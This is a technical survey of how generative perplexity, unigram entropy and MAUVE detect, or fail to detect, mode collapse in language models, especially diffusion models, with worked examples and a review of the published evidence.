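# Detecting mode collapse in language models with MAUVE, generative perplexity and entropy

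## Generated text, perplexity and entropy

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the output of a generative model, relative to the data the model should imitate. A language model with this fault may repeat one phrase to the end of a page, or generate nearly the same page every time. Several popular scores for generated text improve as variety falls, so researchers often report three measures together: generative perplexity (how predictable the text is to a second language model), unigram entropy (how varied the words are within each text) and MAUVE (how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones). Most of the evidence on these measures comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Nearly all of it concerns unprompted text, where the model starts from nothing and fills a passage of set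 length, and little concerns assistants answering users' questions.

### Why researchers score samples

The standard test of a language model measures how much probability the model assigns to human text it did not see in training, so it needs no generated text. An autoregressive model, the dominant kind, produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each next token given the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole passage.

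Diffusion language models don't give a passage's probability as a product of next-token probabilities. Masked diffusion models start from a row of blanks. At each step, a network predicts a token for every blank and the sampler fills in some of them, until no blanks remain. The same passage can be generated by many routes, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the passage and the number of steps, so the sum is infeasible to compute. Other diffusion models refine continuous vectors and convert them to tokens at the end, which replaces the sum with an integral that is no easier to compute.

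What testers can usually compute is a bound:

$$\text{reported value} = -\log p(x) + \text{gap}, \qquad \text{gap} \ge 0$$

The gap is a KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution over hidden routes that the tester assumes with the one that the model implies for the finished text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, note that the gap depends on both the model's structure and the tester's choice, and is generally intractable. Suppose model A has a true value of 3.0 per token and a gap of 0.3, while model B has a true value of 3.1 and a gap of 0.1. The reported values are 3.3 for A and 3.2 for B, so B looks better although A fits the data better.

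A perplexity bound can change substantially even when the model doesn't. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model, and changed only the noise scale of the tester's assumed distribution. A 1% change raised the bound from 34.7 to 37.4. If a valid upper bound for a diffusion model is below an autoregressive model's exact perplexity on the same text, the diffusion model fits that text better. A bound above that value doesn't show which model fits better.

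*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda et al., 2026) reports an exact perplexity for its autoregressive model, 20.49, but only bounds on perplexity for its diffusion models. These bounds range from 7.65 to 36.82, and each is derived from the objective used to train that model. Two of the diffusion models have the same architecture, type of noise and amount of training data but different objectives, and their bounds are 36.82 and 10.97. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from a better fit and how much from a tighter bound.

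Even an exact likelihood would describe only the trained model, and the text it generates also depends on the sampling settings. In this report, a generator is a trained model together with its sampling settings.

The first is the number of sampling steps. The diffusion models in *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, produce 1,024 tokens in 64 steps, while the autoregressive model takes 1,024 steps. With fewer steps, the sampler fills more positions at once, choosing each token independently of the others filled in that step. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk with a text that could begin "They sell" or "She sells" but comes out as "She sell". Many papers instead report the number of network evaluations (NFE), which is usually close to the number of steps but can be lower, because the sampler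 can reuse the network's previous output after a step that changes no token.

Temperature, the other setting, rescales the model's probabilities before each draw. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares them and renormalises, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Temperatures below 1 reduce variety by favouring tokens that were already likely.

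### Two kinds of collapse

Suppose someone draws three texts from a generator and gets these:

- "My brother sells boats boats boats boats boats."
- "The weather in Lisbon is fine is fine is fine."
- "She opened the door the door the door the door."

This is within-sample repetition. Each text is stuck on its own words, yet the three differ from one another. Now suppose the three draws are instead:

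- "The ferry left at noon with forty passengers and a goat."
- "The ferry left at noon with forty passengers and a goat."
- "The ferry left at noon with forty passengers and a goat."

This is across-sample collapse. A reader who saw only one of these texts would not suspect anything wrong, because the fault is how similar the samples are to each other. A generator that changes only the number of passengers from one text to the next has much the same problem.

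Real generators produce the first kind. *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample from a masked diffusion model, run for 50,000 steps, that consists largely of the word "lane". A reader spots this at once. Spotting the second kind requires comparing many samples, which is the main reason a score that treats samples one at a time can miss it.

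### Generative perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a passage of N tokens and a model p,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

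Held-out perplexity and generative perplexity both use this formula, and *Beyond Masks* (2026) defines them with a single equation. For held-out perplexity, x is human text, the same for every model compared, and p is the model under test. For generative perplexity, x is text sampled from the generator under test, and p is a fixed outside model called the scorer. The scorer is usually GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

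When perplexity is measured on held-out text, the text is fixed, so a model can lower its score only by predicting better. Generative perplexity uses a fixed model to score generated text, so a generator can lower its score by producing text that is easier to predict, whether or not people write that way. In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues, a sample that repeats the word "love" has a generative perplexity of 1.5, about a tenth of the value for human text. Lower is better by convention, but a score well below the human one is a reason to inspect the samples.

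### Unigram entropy

The usual guard against such samples is a count of words. Take one sample, compute the share p̂(v) of its tokens that are the token v, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_{v}\hat p(v)\,\log \hat p(v)$$

Papers report the average of H over all samples, usually computed with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. They also call it sample, token, sentence or sequence entropy.

Consider the text "the cat sat on the mat the end", with each word as one token. There are eight tokens. "The" occurs three times, and "cat", "sat", "on", "mat" and "end" once each. The entropy is

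$$-\tfrac{3}{8}\ln\tfrac{3}{8} - 5\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\ln\tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.37 + 1.30 = 1.67 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for eight tokens is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which requires eight different words. The minimum is zero, when one word is repeated eight times. Entropy therefore works as intended on the "lane" and "love" samples.

Entropy ignores token order, so "end the mat on sat the cat the" also scores 1.67. It is also computed within each sample, so it misses repetition across samples. A model that prints only the sentence about the cat still averages 1.67 over a million draws, even though its samples are all identical. High entropy doesn't prove quality either, since random tokens are varied too.

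### What human text scores

Neither number means much without the value for human text, which depends on the corpus. Researchers often use OpenWebText or LM1B. OpenWebText is a public recreation of WebText, the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. It holds about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit in posts with at least three points. Researchers usually cut it into passages of 1,024 tokens. Pynadath and colleagues regard OpenWebText's similarity to WebText as a reason to accept GPT-2 as a stand-in for the data. LM1B, the One Billion Word Benchmark, was introduced in 2013 and consists of news text with its sentences shuffled, so consecutive sentences are unrelated. Its designers wanted to compare models on single sentences, and it is a poor test of anything longer. Passages from it usually have 128 tokens.

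| Human text | Tokens per passage | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Unigram entropy (nats) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 1,024 | 17.1 | 5.48 | Franca and Tong |
| OpenWebText | 1,024 | 14.9–15.1 | 5.44 | Jiang and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | 1,024 | 14.8 | 5.44 | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | 128 | 26.0 | 4.28 | Jiang and colleagues |
| LM1B | 128 | 56.9 | 4.33 | Franca and Tong |

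Full-length human passages from OpenWebText have an average perplexity of about 15 to 17 and an average entropy of about 5.4 to 5.5 nats. The spread may come from the choice of passages, since Franca and Tong took theirs from the training part of the corpus and Jiang and colleagues used the validation part. Single passages vary more than these averages do. Pynadath and colleagues found that the middle half of validation passages have an entropy between 5.37 and 5.55 nats.

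Two other published reference figures need care. Pynadath and colleagues use 17.54 as a target for generative perplexity, but that number is the held-out perplexity of a trained autoregressive model, not a GPT-2 Large score. Zekri and colleagues give 5.60 to 5.70 as the entropy of natural OpenWebText and cite Zheng and colleagues, who reported that range for model output. If that range is used as the human standard, a generator with an entropy of 5.65 will seem typical, even though its entropy is higher than that of three quarters of real passages.

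The table also shows why scores for passages of different lengths should not be compared. When Jiang and colleagues cut OpenWebText passages to their first 128 tokens, perplexity rose from about 15 to 26. The scoring model has little context for the first tokens of any passage, and those tokens make up a larger share of a short one. Entropy fell by more than a nat because a shorter text can contain fewer different tokens. The maximum entropy for 128 tokens is ln 128, or 4.85 nats, which is below the usual value for human passages of 1,024 tokens. Factors other than length also affect perplexity. LM1B passages have twice the perplexity of OpenWebText passages of the same length, and LM1B's shuffled sentences are a likely cause.

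Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a similar problem. Suppose a passage has a total negative log-probability of 300 nats. Its perplexity is about 20 if it is split into 100 tokens, but about 12 if it is split into 120. Entropy also changes, because different tokens are being counted. Most work on OpenWebText uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, but Jiang and colleagues trained their copy of the RePlaid model with the Qwen3 tokenizer, which has a much larger vocabulary.

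Minor conventions, such as units and averaging methods, can also make comparisons between papers misleading. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reports unigram entropy in bits; the 5.44 nats for human text equals 7.85 bits. It also averages the perplexities of individual samples, whereas Jiang and colleagues average the log-probabilities over all tokens before taking the exponential. For two samples of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 40, the first method gives 25 and the second gives 20.

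### Why the scores appear together

Perplexity and entropy fail on different texts, so reporting both scores catches bad text that one alone would miss. The "love" sample has an excellent perplexity but almost no entropy. *UNIFUSION* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the diffusion model DiffuGPT-S produces noise-like output when run for only 16 steps. That output has a healthy-looking entropy of 5.51 nats but a perplexity of 494.

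Generative perplexity and entropy are each averaged over samples scored one at a time, so they can miss a model that produces the same well-formed sentence in every sample. MAUVE instead compares the whole set of generated texts with a set of human texts, using clustered numerical representations of both. It returns a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for closer resemblance. Wang and colleagues made MAUVE their primary measure after finding that they could make generative perplexity arbitrarily low by tuning their sampler, which also lowered entropy.

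## How MAUVE compares generated text with human text

MAUVE measures how similarly human and generated texts are distributed across different kinds of text. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduced the score for autoregressive models that continue a human-written prompt, but researchers usually test diffusion language models without a prompt.

### The algorithm

The 2021 version has eight steps:

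1. Collect the texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 human and 5,000 generated ones.
2. Turn each text into a vector with an encoder, a model whose internal activations summarise the text. The default encoder is GPT-2 Large, which is also the usual scorer for generative perplexity.
3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. Keep enough directions to preserve 90% of the variance, and scale every vector to length 1.
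4. Pool the human and generated vectors and group them with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. The default is 500 clusters.
5. Count the share of human texts in each cluster. These shares form the distribution P. The shares of generated texts form the distribution Q.
6. Mix the two distributions, R = λP + (1−λ)Q, for a range of values of λ between 0 and 1.
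7. For each mixture, compute two KL divergences, summing over clusters j:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q|R)=\sum_j Q_j\ln\frac{Q_j}{R_j}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P|R)=\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{R_j}$$

8. Plot exp(−c·KL(Q|R)) on the horizontal axis against exp(−c·KL(P|R)) on the vertical axis, with c = 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

KL(Q|R) penalises text unlike the reference by growing when the generator puts many texts into clusters where human texts are rare. KL(P|R) grows when many human texts fall into clusters that the generator seldom reaches, so it penalises missing kinds of text. The mixture R keeps both values finite. Without it, a single cluster with human texts but no generated ones would make KL(P|Q) infinite.

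Suppose there are only two clusters, news and recipes, and human texts divide evenly between them, so P = (0.5, 0.5). A collapsed generator writes only news, so Q = (1, 0). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is R = (0.75, 0.25), and

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q|R)=\ln\frac{1}{0.75}\approx 0.288$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P|R)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}\approx 0.144$$

Multiplying the divergences by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.24, 0.49). A better generator writes 60% news and 40% recipes, so Q = (0.6, 0.4) and R = (0.55, 0.45). Both divergences are about 0.005, and the point is about (0.975, 0.975). The area under the curve traced by all values of λ is about 0.28 for the collapsed generator and 0.998 for the better one.

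The collapsed generator's only fault is that it writes no recipes, but because shares must add up to 1, it also writes too much news. This raises both KL(P|R) and KL(Q|R), and KL(Q|R) is the larger at λ = 0.5. At the ends of the curve, the divergences differ in how large they become. KL(P|R) grows without limit as λ approaches 0, because R approaches Q, which contains no recipes. KL(Q|R) rises only to ln 2, or 0.69, as λ approaches 1 and R approaches P.

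The area alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, prove that swapping P and Q leaves the score unchanged. A generator that writes only news when people write both kinds therefore scores 0.28, and so does one that writes both kinds when people write only news. A tester has to look at the curve or the clusters to tell these cases apart.

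The MAUVE score also depends on the constant c. With c = 1, the collapsed generator's point would be (0.75, 0.87) instead of (0.24, 0.49). Pillutla and colleagues found that changing c altered the scores but not the order of the generators, and they chose c = 5 because it gave a useful spread of scores. A MAUVE score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without other scores from the same set-up.

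### What the clusters hide

MAUVE counts how many texts fall into each cluster and ignores how they differ inside it. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, express the loss as an identity:

$$\text{KL over texts} = \text{KL over clusters} + \text{average KL within clusters}$$

The cluster-based calculation drops the last term, which is never negative. Apart from sampling noise, clustering can therefore make two distributions look more alike than they are, but never less alike.

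A high MAUVE doesn't rule out across-sample collapse. As an extreme example, suppose a generator can produce only one text per cluster, and produces it as often as human texts fall in that cluster. With 500 clusters, 5,000 draws would contain each text ten times on average, yet P and Q would be equal and MAUVE would be 1, the score of a perfect generator. If the 500 texts were ordinary human passages, generative perplexity and unigram entropy would look normal too. Such a generator is unlikely to arise by accident, because MAUVE computes the clusters from the pooled human and generated texts, so the repeated texts would shift the clusters.

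Milder versions are easier to imagine. Pillutla and colleagues inspected the clusters for a set of news articles, half of them written by Grover, a model built to generate news. Among the 21 largest clusters, seven contained articles from only one or two websites. Another contained articles from Canadian newspapers and one Baltimore newspaper, and another contained articles from three investment sites. If a model wrote the same stock report every time it wrote about investing, those reports would still fall in the investment cluster.

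### The 2021 validation

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on differences that earlier research had established. In their main experiment, they gave each of the four sizes of GPT-2 the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles, and the model continued the text to at most 1,024 tokens. They then compared the generated texts with the original articles.

The experiments varied the decoding method, which turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token and tends to repeat the same text in a loop. Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, such as 0.95. Earlier work had found that greedy decoding produced the worst text of the three and nucleus sampling the best.

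| GPT-2 size | Decoding | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Human-likeness score from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ancestral | 101.9 | 0.589 | −27.5 |
| Small | Nucleus | 23.8 | 0.878 | −15.8 |
| Medium | Ancestral | 129.3 | 0.373 | −30.8 |
| Medium | Nucleus | 21.1 | 0.915 | −3.4 |
| Large | Ancestral | 30.1 | 0.845 | −6.9 |
| Large | Nucleus | 13.5 | 0.936 | 12.6 |
| XL | Greedy | 1.3 | 0.016 | not rated |
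| XL | Ancestral | 31.9 | 0.882 | 9.0 |
| XL | Nucleus | 14.1 | 0.940 | 15.7 |
| Human text | | 12.6 | | 47.3 |

MAUVE ranked the decoding methods in the expected order for every model size, but generative perplexity did not. Greedy decoding had by far the lowest perplexity, although 86% of the XL model's greedy texts ended in a repeated phrase. Ranking the methods by their distance from the human perplexity of 12.6 still puts greedy decoding (11.3 points away) ahead of ancestral sampling (19.3 points away).

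A decoder built to match human perplexity showed the problem more clearly. It chose the first 15% of tokens at random, then picked each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human value. The resulting text was gibberish, with a perplexity of 12.55 and a MAUVE score of at most 0.06.

Larger models also scored higher under nucleus sampling. Under ancestral sampling, GPT-2 Medium scored lower than GPT-2 Small. Medium's score from readers was also lower, which supports the result. Generative perplexity ranks the two models in the same order.

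The last test varied the length of the generated text. Generated text tends to wander as it gets longer, so a good measure should give longer text a worse score. MAUVE fell with length for all model sizes, but generative perplexity rose and fell for some models. The Fréchet distance, which is the distance between bell-shaped distributions fitted to the two sets of vectors, indicated that longer text was better. The test assumes that quality falls with length, since readers did not rate texts of different lengths.

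All these results concern text that is poor or repetitive within a single sample. Every generated text began with a different human opening, which the encoder received along with the continuation. No generator could return the same page every time in this design, so the validation provides little evidence about whether MAUVE detects collapse across samples.

### The human study

To get the readers' scores, Pillutla and colleagues recruited 214 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared text from nine sources: humans, and each of the four GPT-2 sizes with either ancestral or nucleus sampling. In each comparison, a worker saw one prompt with two continuations of at most 256 tokens and chose which was more interesting, which made more sense and which was more likely to be by a human. Each of the 36 pairs of sources received 90 ratings.

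The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. It gives each source a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often readers prefer one source to the other. The model predicts that readers would pick human text over text from the best generator, GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling, 58% of the time.

They then compared the readers' rankings of the eight generators with the ranking from each automatic score. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. MAUVE's correlation with the readers' rankings was 0.952 for human-likeness, 0.810 for interest and 0.857 for sense. For generative perplexity, measured as distance from the human value, the correlations were 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738.

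To allow for random variation between runs, Pillutla and colleagues' follow-up paper moved each generator's score up or down by one standard deviation and reported the lowest correlation that any combination produced. MAUVE's correlations fell to 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762, while generative perplexity's stayed the same. MAUVE still led on all three questions, but by only 0.02 to 0.07. With eight generators, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by about 0.02.

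Readers found GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling more human-like than GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling, and GPT-2 Large with ancestral sampling more human-like than GPT-2 Small with nucleus sampling. In both comparisons, MAUVE was higher for the smaller model, whose decoding was more cautious because nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens.

Like the other tests, the study did not assess variety across samples, because each comparison showed only one continuation per source. The correlations therefore support MAUVE only as a measure of quality.

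### Estimation error

The follow-up also analyses how far an estimate from finite samples can be from the true value. With n texts from each source and k clusters, the error has two parts. The first comes from noise in the cluster counts and is at most about √(k/n) + k/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second arises because grouping texts into clusters hides differences between them, and it is about 1/k if the clusters are well chosen. Using more clusters reduces the second error but increases the first, because each cluster contains fewer texts.

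The two parts balance when k grows in proportion to the cube root of n. For 5,000 texts the cube root is about 17, far below the default of 500 clusters. The default can still be consistent with the formula, which omits constants and covers the worst case. The counting error is smaller if a few clusters hold most of the texts, and Pillutla and colleagues use this to justify a large k.

The theorem gives limited support to reported MAUVE scores. Its bound on the total error applies to the "frontier integral", which averages the divergences along the curve, not to the area under the curve. The theorem also shows only that some division into k groups achieves the 1/k error, not that k-means finds it. The evidence for the default settings is mainly experimental and depends on the sample size, the encoder and other details of the set-up.

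The analysis led to one change in how the algorithm handles clusters that contain texts from only one of the two sources, which leave the other source with a count of zero. Between 2% and 8% of the counts were zero for ancestral and nucleus sampling, and about 29% to 37% for greedy decoding. A zero in a sample doesn't prove that the generator never writes such text, so the newer version adds half a text to every count before computing the shares. In the GPT-2 experiment, the change raised the XL model's score under ancestral sampling from 0.882 to 0.908 but left the ranking of the generators unchanged.

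### Precision and recall

MAUVE merges two kinds of error into one number, so a pair of separate scores would be more useful for detecting collapse. Image generation researchers have such a pair. Generative precision is the share of generated items that lie close to a real item, and generative recall is the share of real items that lie close to a generated one. Item A is close to item B if it is no farther from B than B's k-th nearest neighbour in B's own set. A collapsed generator with good samples should have high precision and low recall.

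Pillutla and colleagues computed precision and recall for the GPT-2 texts, and the results were largely the reverse of what they expected. Precision fell as models grew, which would mean that the smallest GPT-2 writes the most human-like text. Precision was highest at p = 1, where nucleus sampling discards nothing, although earlier work had found the most human-like text at p between 0.9 and 0.95. Recall was highest at p = 0.9, although discarding more tokens should reduce variety. Only the rise in recall with model size matched their expectations. The trends were the same for every k from 1 to 25.

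On faces generated by one image model, precision and recall followed the trade-off between quality and variety. But across generations of image models, the oldest had the highest precision. Pillutla and colleagues conclude that finding separate scores for quality and variety that work across model families remains an open problem.

### Clusters, divergence or encoder

The 2021 paper attributed MAUVE's success to its new divergence, the area under the curve. Pimentel and colleagues doubted this, because the algorithm computes that divergence only on clusters, not on texts. They computed five divergences in two ways, using the same eight types of GPT-2 generator and the readers' scores from the original study. The five included the area under the curve, the KL divergence in each direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages KL(P|R) and KL(Q|R) at λ = 0.5.

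The researchers compared the sets of texts in two ways. The first followed MAUVE, with 500 clusters of GPT-2 XL embeddings. For the second, they fitted a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, to each set of texts and compared the probabilities that the two models gave, without using clusters or embeddings.

Pimentel and colleagues first checked which method better reproduced the probabilities that the generators assigned to their own texts. The 5-gram estimates correlated strongly with these probabilities, while the cluster-based estimates correlated negatively, so clusters approximate the distribution over texts poorly. Yet all five divergences matched readers' judgments more closely when computed on clusters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL(Q|P) did slightly better than the area under the curve that MAUVE uses. They concluded that MAUVE works because of its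 clusters and that its new divergence is unnecessary.

One experiment tested what the clusters capture by comparing 2,500 human web articles with another 2,500 that had been altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the divergences, and the altered texts scored closer to human text than GPT-2 XL's output did. Cutting the articles to a third of their length had a larger effect. Deleting all common function words, or shuffling the words, made the texts appear completely different from the originals. Swapping the first halves of articles also increased the divergences, so the clusters reflect some coherence between sentences. A generator could apparently make certain obvious grammatical errors throughout its output with almost no effect on its MAUVE score.

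The 2023 paper replies to the claim about clusters. Pillutla and colleagues kept the embeddings but replaced k-means with other ways of estimating the divergences, such as counting the nearest neighbours of each text or training a classifier to separate the two sets. With suitable settings, these methods ranked the generators almost as the clusters did, and agreed with readers about as well. The researchers then kept the general method but changed the representation of the text:

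| Representation of the text | Lowest correlation with readers on human-likeness |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.928 |
| Overlap of three-token sequences | 0.500 |
| Overlap of longer sequences, gaps allowed | 0.286 |
| Model probabilities, no embeddings | 0.371 |

The reply is convincing on this point. The 5-gram method of Pimentel and colleagues used neither clusters nor embeddings, so their results could not show which of the two mattered. The later experiments tested the two separately and suggest that the embeddings matter more. The two papers agree about the divergence more than their wording suggests, because the follow-up also found that other divergences, computed on the same clusters, ranked the generators almost identically.

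MAUVE agreed with readers slightly better with GloVe embeddings than with GPT-2 embeddings, even though the GloVe version ignores word order. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, so a shuffled text has the same average vector as the original. The GPT-2 version can distinguish the two texts. None of the eight generators shuffled its words, so ignoring word order could not reduce agreement with readers in the human study. High agreement on these generators is therefore weak evidence that a score detects faults none of them had.

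## What the mathematics says the scores can detect

A score's formula shows how the score responds to faults, even those that no tested generator has. The formulas for generative perplexity and unigram entropy show that no values of the two scores, however good, rule out a generator with only two or three outputs. MAUVE can rule out such a generator, but it misses other losses of variety.

### Perplexity as a sum of two terms

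Let G(x) be the probability that the generator produces the whole text x, and R(x) the probability that the scorer assigns to it. (R here is the scorer, not the mixture used in MAUVE.) All texts have L tokens. The logarithm of generative perplexity is the average of −log R(x) over generated texts, divided by L. For any single text,

$$-\log R(x) = -\log G(x) + \log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$$

Averaging over texts from G turns the first term on the right into the entropy of G and the second into a KL divergence:

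$$\log(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G|R)\right]$$

H(G) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about which whole text the generator will produce, and it measures the diversity a tester wants to know. KL(G|R) is zero if the generator reproduces the scorer's distribution exactly, and positive otherwise. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity either by becoming more like the scorer or by becoming less varied, and the score gives only the sum of the two terms. Pynadath and colleagues used this decomposition to explain why small changes in entropy can reverse rankings. They note that if KL stays the same, a loss of δ nats of entropy per token multiplies perplexity by e^(−δ). A loss of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 10%.

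Held-out perplexity has the same form with the roles reversed. If human text follows the distribution P and M is the model under test,

$$\log(\text{held-out perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P|M)\right]$$

The entropy now belongs to the human text, which is the same for every model, so only the divergence can differ.

Suppose only four texts exist, each one token long, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares five generators. Those that drop some texts keep the others in their original proportions.

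| Generator | Joint entropy (nats) | KL divergence from scorer (nats) | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the scorer exactly | 1.28 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Drops the fourth text | 1.06 | 0.11 | 3.21 |
| Drops the third and fourth texts | 0.68 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| Always prints the first text | 0 | 0.92 | 2.50 |
| Always prints the fourth text | 0 | 2.30 | 10.00 |

A generator that copies the scorer perfectly gets 3.60, and its score improves as it drops the less likely texts. No generator can score below 2.50, because an average of −log R(x) can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged. Franca and Tong prove that, for any scorer, the generator with the best possible score outputs the scorer's most probable text every time.

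Partial collapse also improves the score. Franca and Tong consider a generator that prints the scorer's most probable text with probability α and otherwise samples from the scorer. Log perplexity falls linearly as α rises, and in the four-text example perplexity is 3.00 when α is 0.5. However, collapse onto a text to which the scorer assigns low probability makes perplexity worse, as the last row of the table shows. A low value is therefore a sign of text that is easy to predict, whether or not the generator has collapsed.

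### The small cost of missing texts

Franca and Tong write that KL(G|R) does not penalize a generator for dropping modes, which means never producing whole kinds of text. This is slightly too strong, since the divergence in the table rises from 0 to 0.92 as the generator narrows to the first text. But entropy falls by 1.28 at the same time, so perplexity still improves.

The penalty is also very small for long texts. If a generator keeps only some of the scorer's texts, in their original proportions, KL(G|R) equals −ln of the total probability the scorer gives those texts. Dropping texts that make up half the total probability adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over 1,024 tokens, this is 0.0007 nats per token, which on its own would raise perplexity by less than 0.1%. Keeping only a millionth of the probability adds 13.8 nats, enough to raise perplexity by 1.4% over the same length.

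Generative perplexity can miss mode collapse because the fall in entropy offsets the rise in KL divergence. Suppose the scorer gives N texts equal probability. If a generator that produced them equally often now produces only one, its entropy falls by ln N and its KL divergence from the scorer rises by ln N, so perplexity stays the same. Generative perplexity doesn't change when a generator loses texts of average difficulty, and it improves when the lost texts are harder than average for the scorer to predict.

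The reason is the direction of the divergence. KL(G|R) is an average over generated texts, so a text the generator never produces contributes nothing to it. KL(R|G) is an average over the scorer's texts and becomes infinite if the generator gives any of them zero probability. Held-out perplexity uses this second direction, with human text in place of the scorer's. If the four texts were human and all appeared in the test data, a model that gave the fourth zero probability would have infinite held-out perplexity, although its generative perplexity of 3.21 would be better than a perfect model's.

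### Four kinds of entropy

Subtracting the joint entropy H(G) from log perplexity would leave only the divergence, but researchers report unigram entropy, which can be far from H(G). Human passages from OpenWebText have a perplexity of about 15 under GPT-2 Large, so their log perplexity is about 2.7 nats per token. Because KL divergence is never negative, the decomposition implies that their joint entropy is at most 2.7 nats per token. Their unigram entropy is 5.44 nats, at least twice as much, and subtracting it would give an impossible divergence of −2.7 nats per token.

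Franca and Tong distinguish four quantities:

- Joint entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole texts. Dividing it by L makes it comparable with the others.
- Position-wise entropy is the entropy of the tokens that different samples place at the same position, averaged over positions.
- Pooled entropy is the entropy of all tokens from all samples, counted together.
- Unigram entropy is the entropy of the tokens within one sample, averaged over samples.

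Four generators that write four-word texts from a vocabulary of four colours show how these differ. Every random choice is uniform and can repeat a word.

| Generator | Unigram | Position-wise | Pooled | Joint, per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "red green blue white" | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Picks one word and prints it four times | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Picks two words and prints the pair twice | 0.52 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
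| Picks all four words independently | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Two chains of inequalities always hold:

$$\frac{H_{\text{joint}}}{L} \le H_{\text{position}} \le H_{\text{pooled}}, \qquad H_{\text{unigram}} \le H_{\text{pooled}}$$

Pooled entropy is the largest because mixing several distributions gives at least as much entropy as they have on average, whether the mixing is over positions or over samples. Joint entropy per token can't exceed position-wise entropy because, on average, knowing one word never makes another harder to predict. The difference between L times the position-wise entropy and the joint entropy is the total correlation, which measures how strongly the positions depend on each other. It is zero only if they are independent, as in the last row.

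No such inequality links unigram entropy to joint entropy. Unigram entropy is highest for the first generator in the table, which has no variety, and lower for the last, which has as much variety as the vocabulary allows. When Pynadath and colleagues compare perplexity-entropy curves, they assume that the two entropies rank generators in the same order. They argue that unigram entropy approximates position-wise entropy, which is an upper limit on joint entropy per token. The approximation fails for the first generator, and even where it holds, a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee a higher joint entropy. The assumption is more plausible for generators that don't collapse across samples, but such collapse is one of the things a tester is trying to detect.

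Token counts can still give some information about variety across samples. Jiang and colleagues report pooled entropy minus unigram entropy, which is about 2.1 nats for human passages of 1,024 tokens. The difference is zero when every sample is the same, but also when the samples are shuffled versions of one text, because token counts don't depend on word order.

### Why testers can't measure joint entropy

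The GPT-2 vocabulary allows about 10^4,814 possible texts of 1,024 tokens. The simplest estimate of joint entropy replaces each text's probability with its frequency among the samples. If a tester draws 1,024 samples and all differ, each has a frequency of 1/1,024 and the estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. The estimate is the same whether the generator can produce a billion texts or vastly more. For a billion equally likely texts, the true entropy is 20.7 nats.

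Duplicates reveal only severe collapse. Among 1,024 draws from a billion equally likely texts, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Better estimators don't solve the problem. Franca and Tong cite proofs that reliable estimation requires the number of samples to grow with the number of possible texts, unless the tester assumes some structure, such as each token depending only on the few before it.

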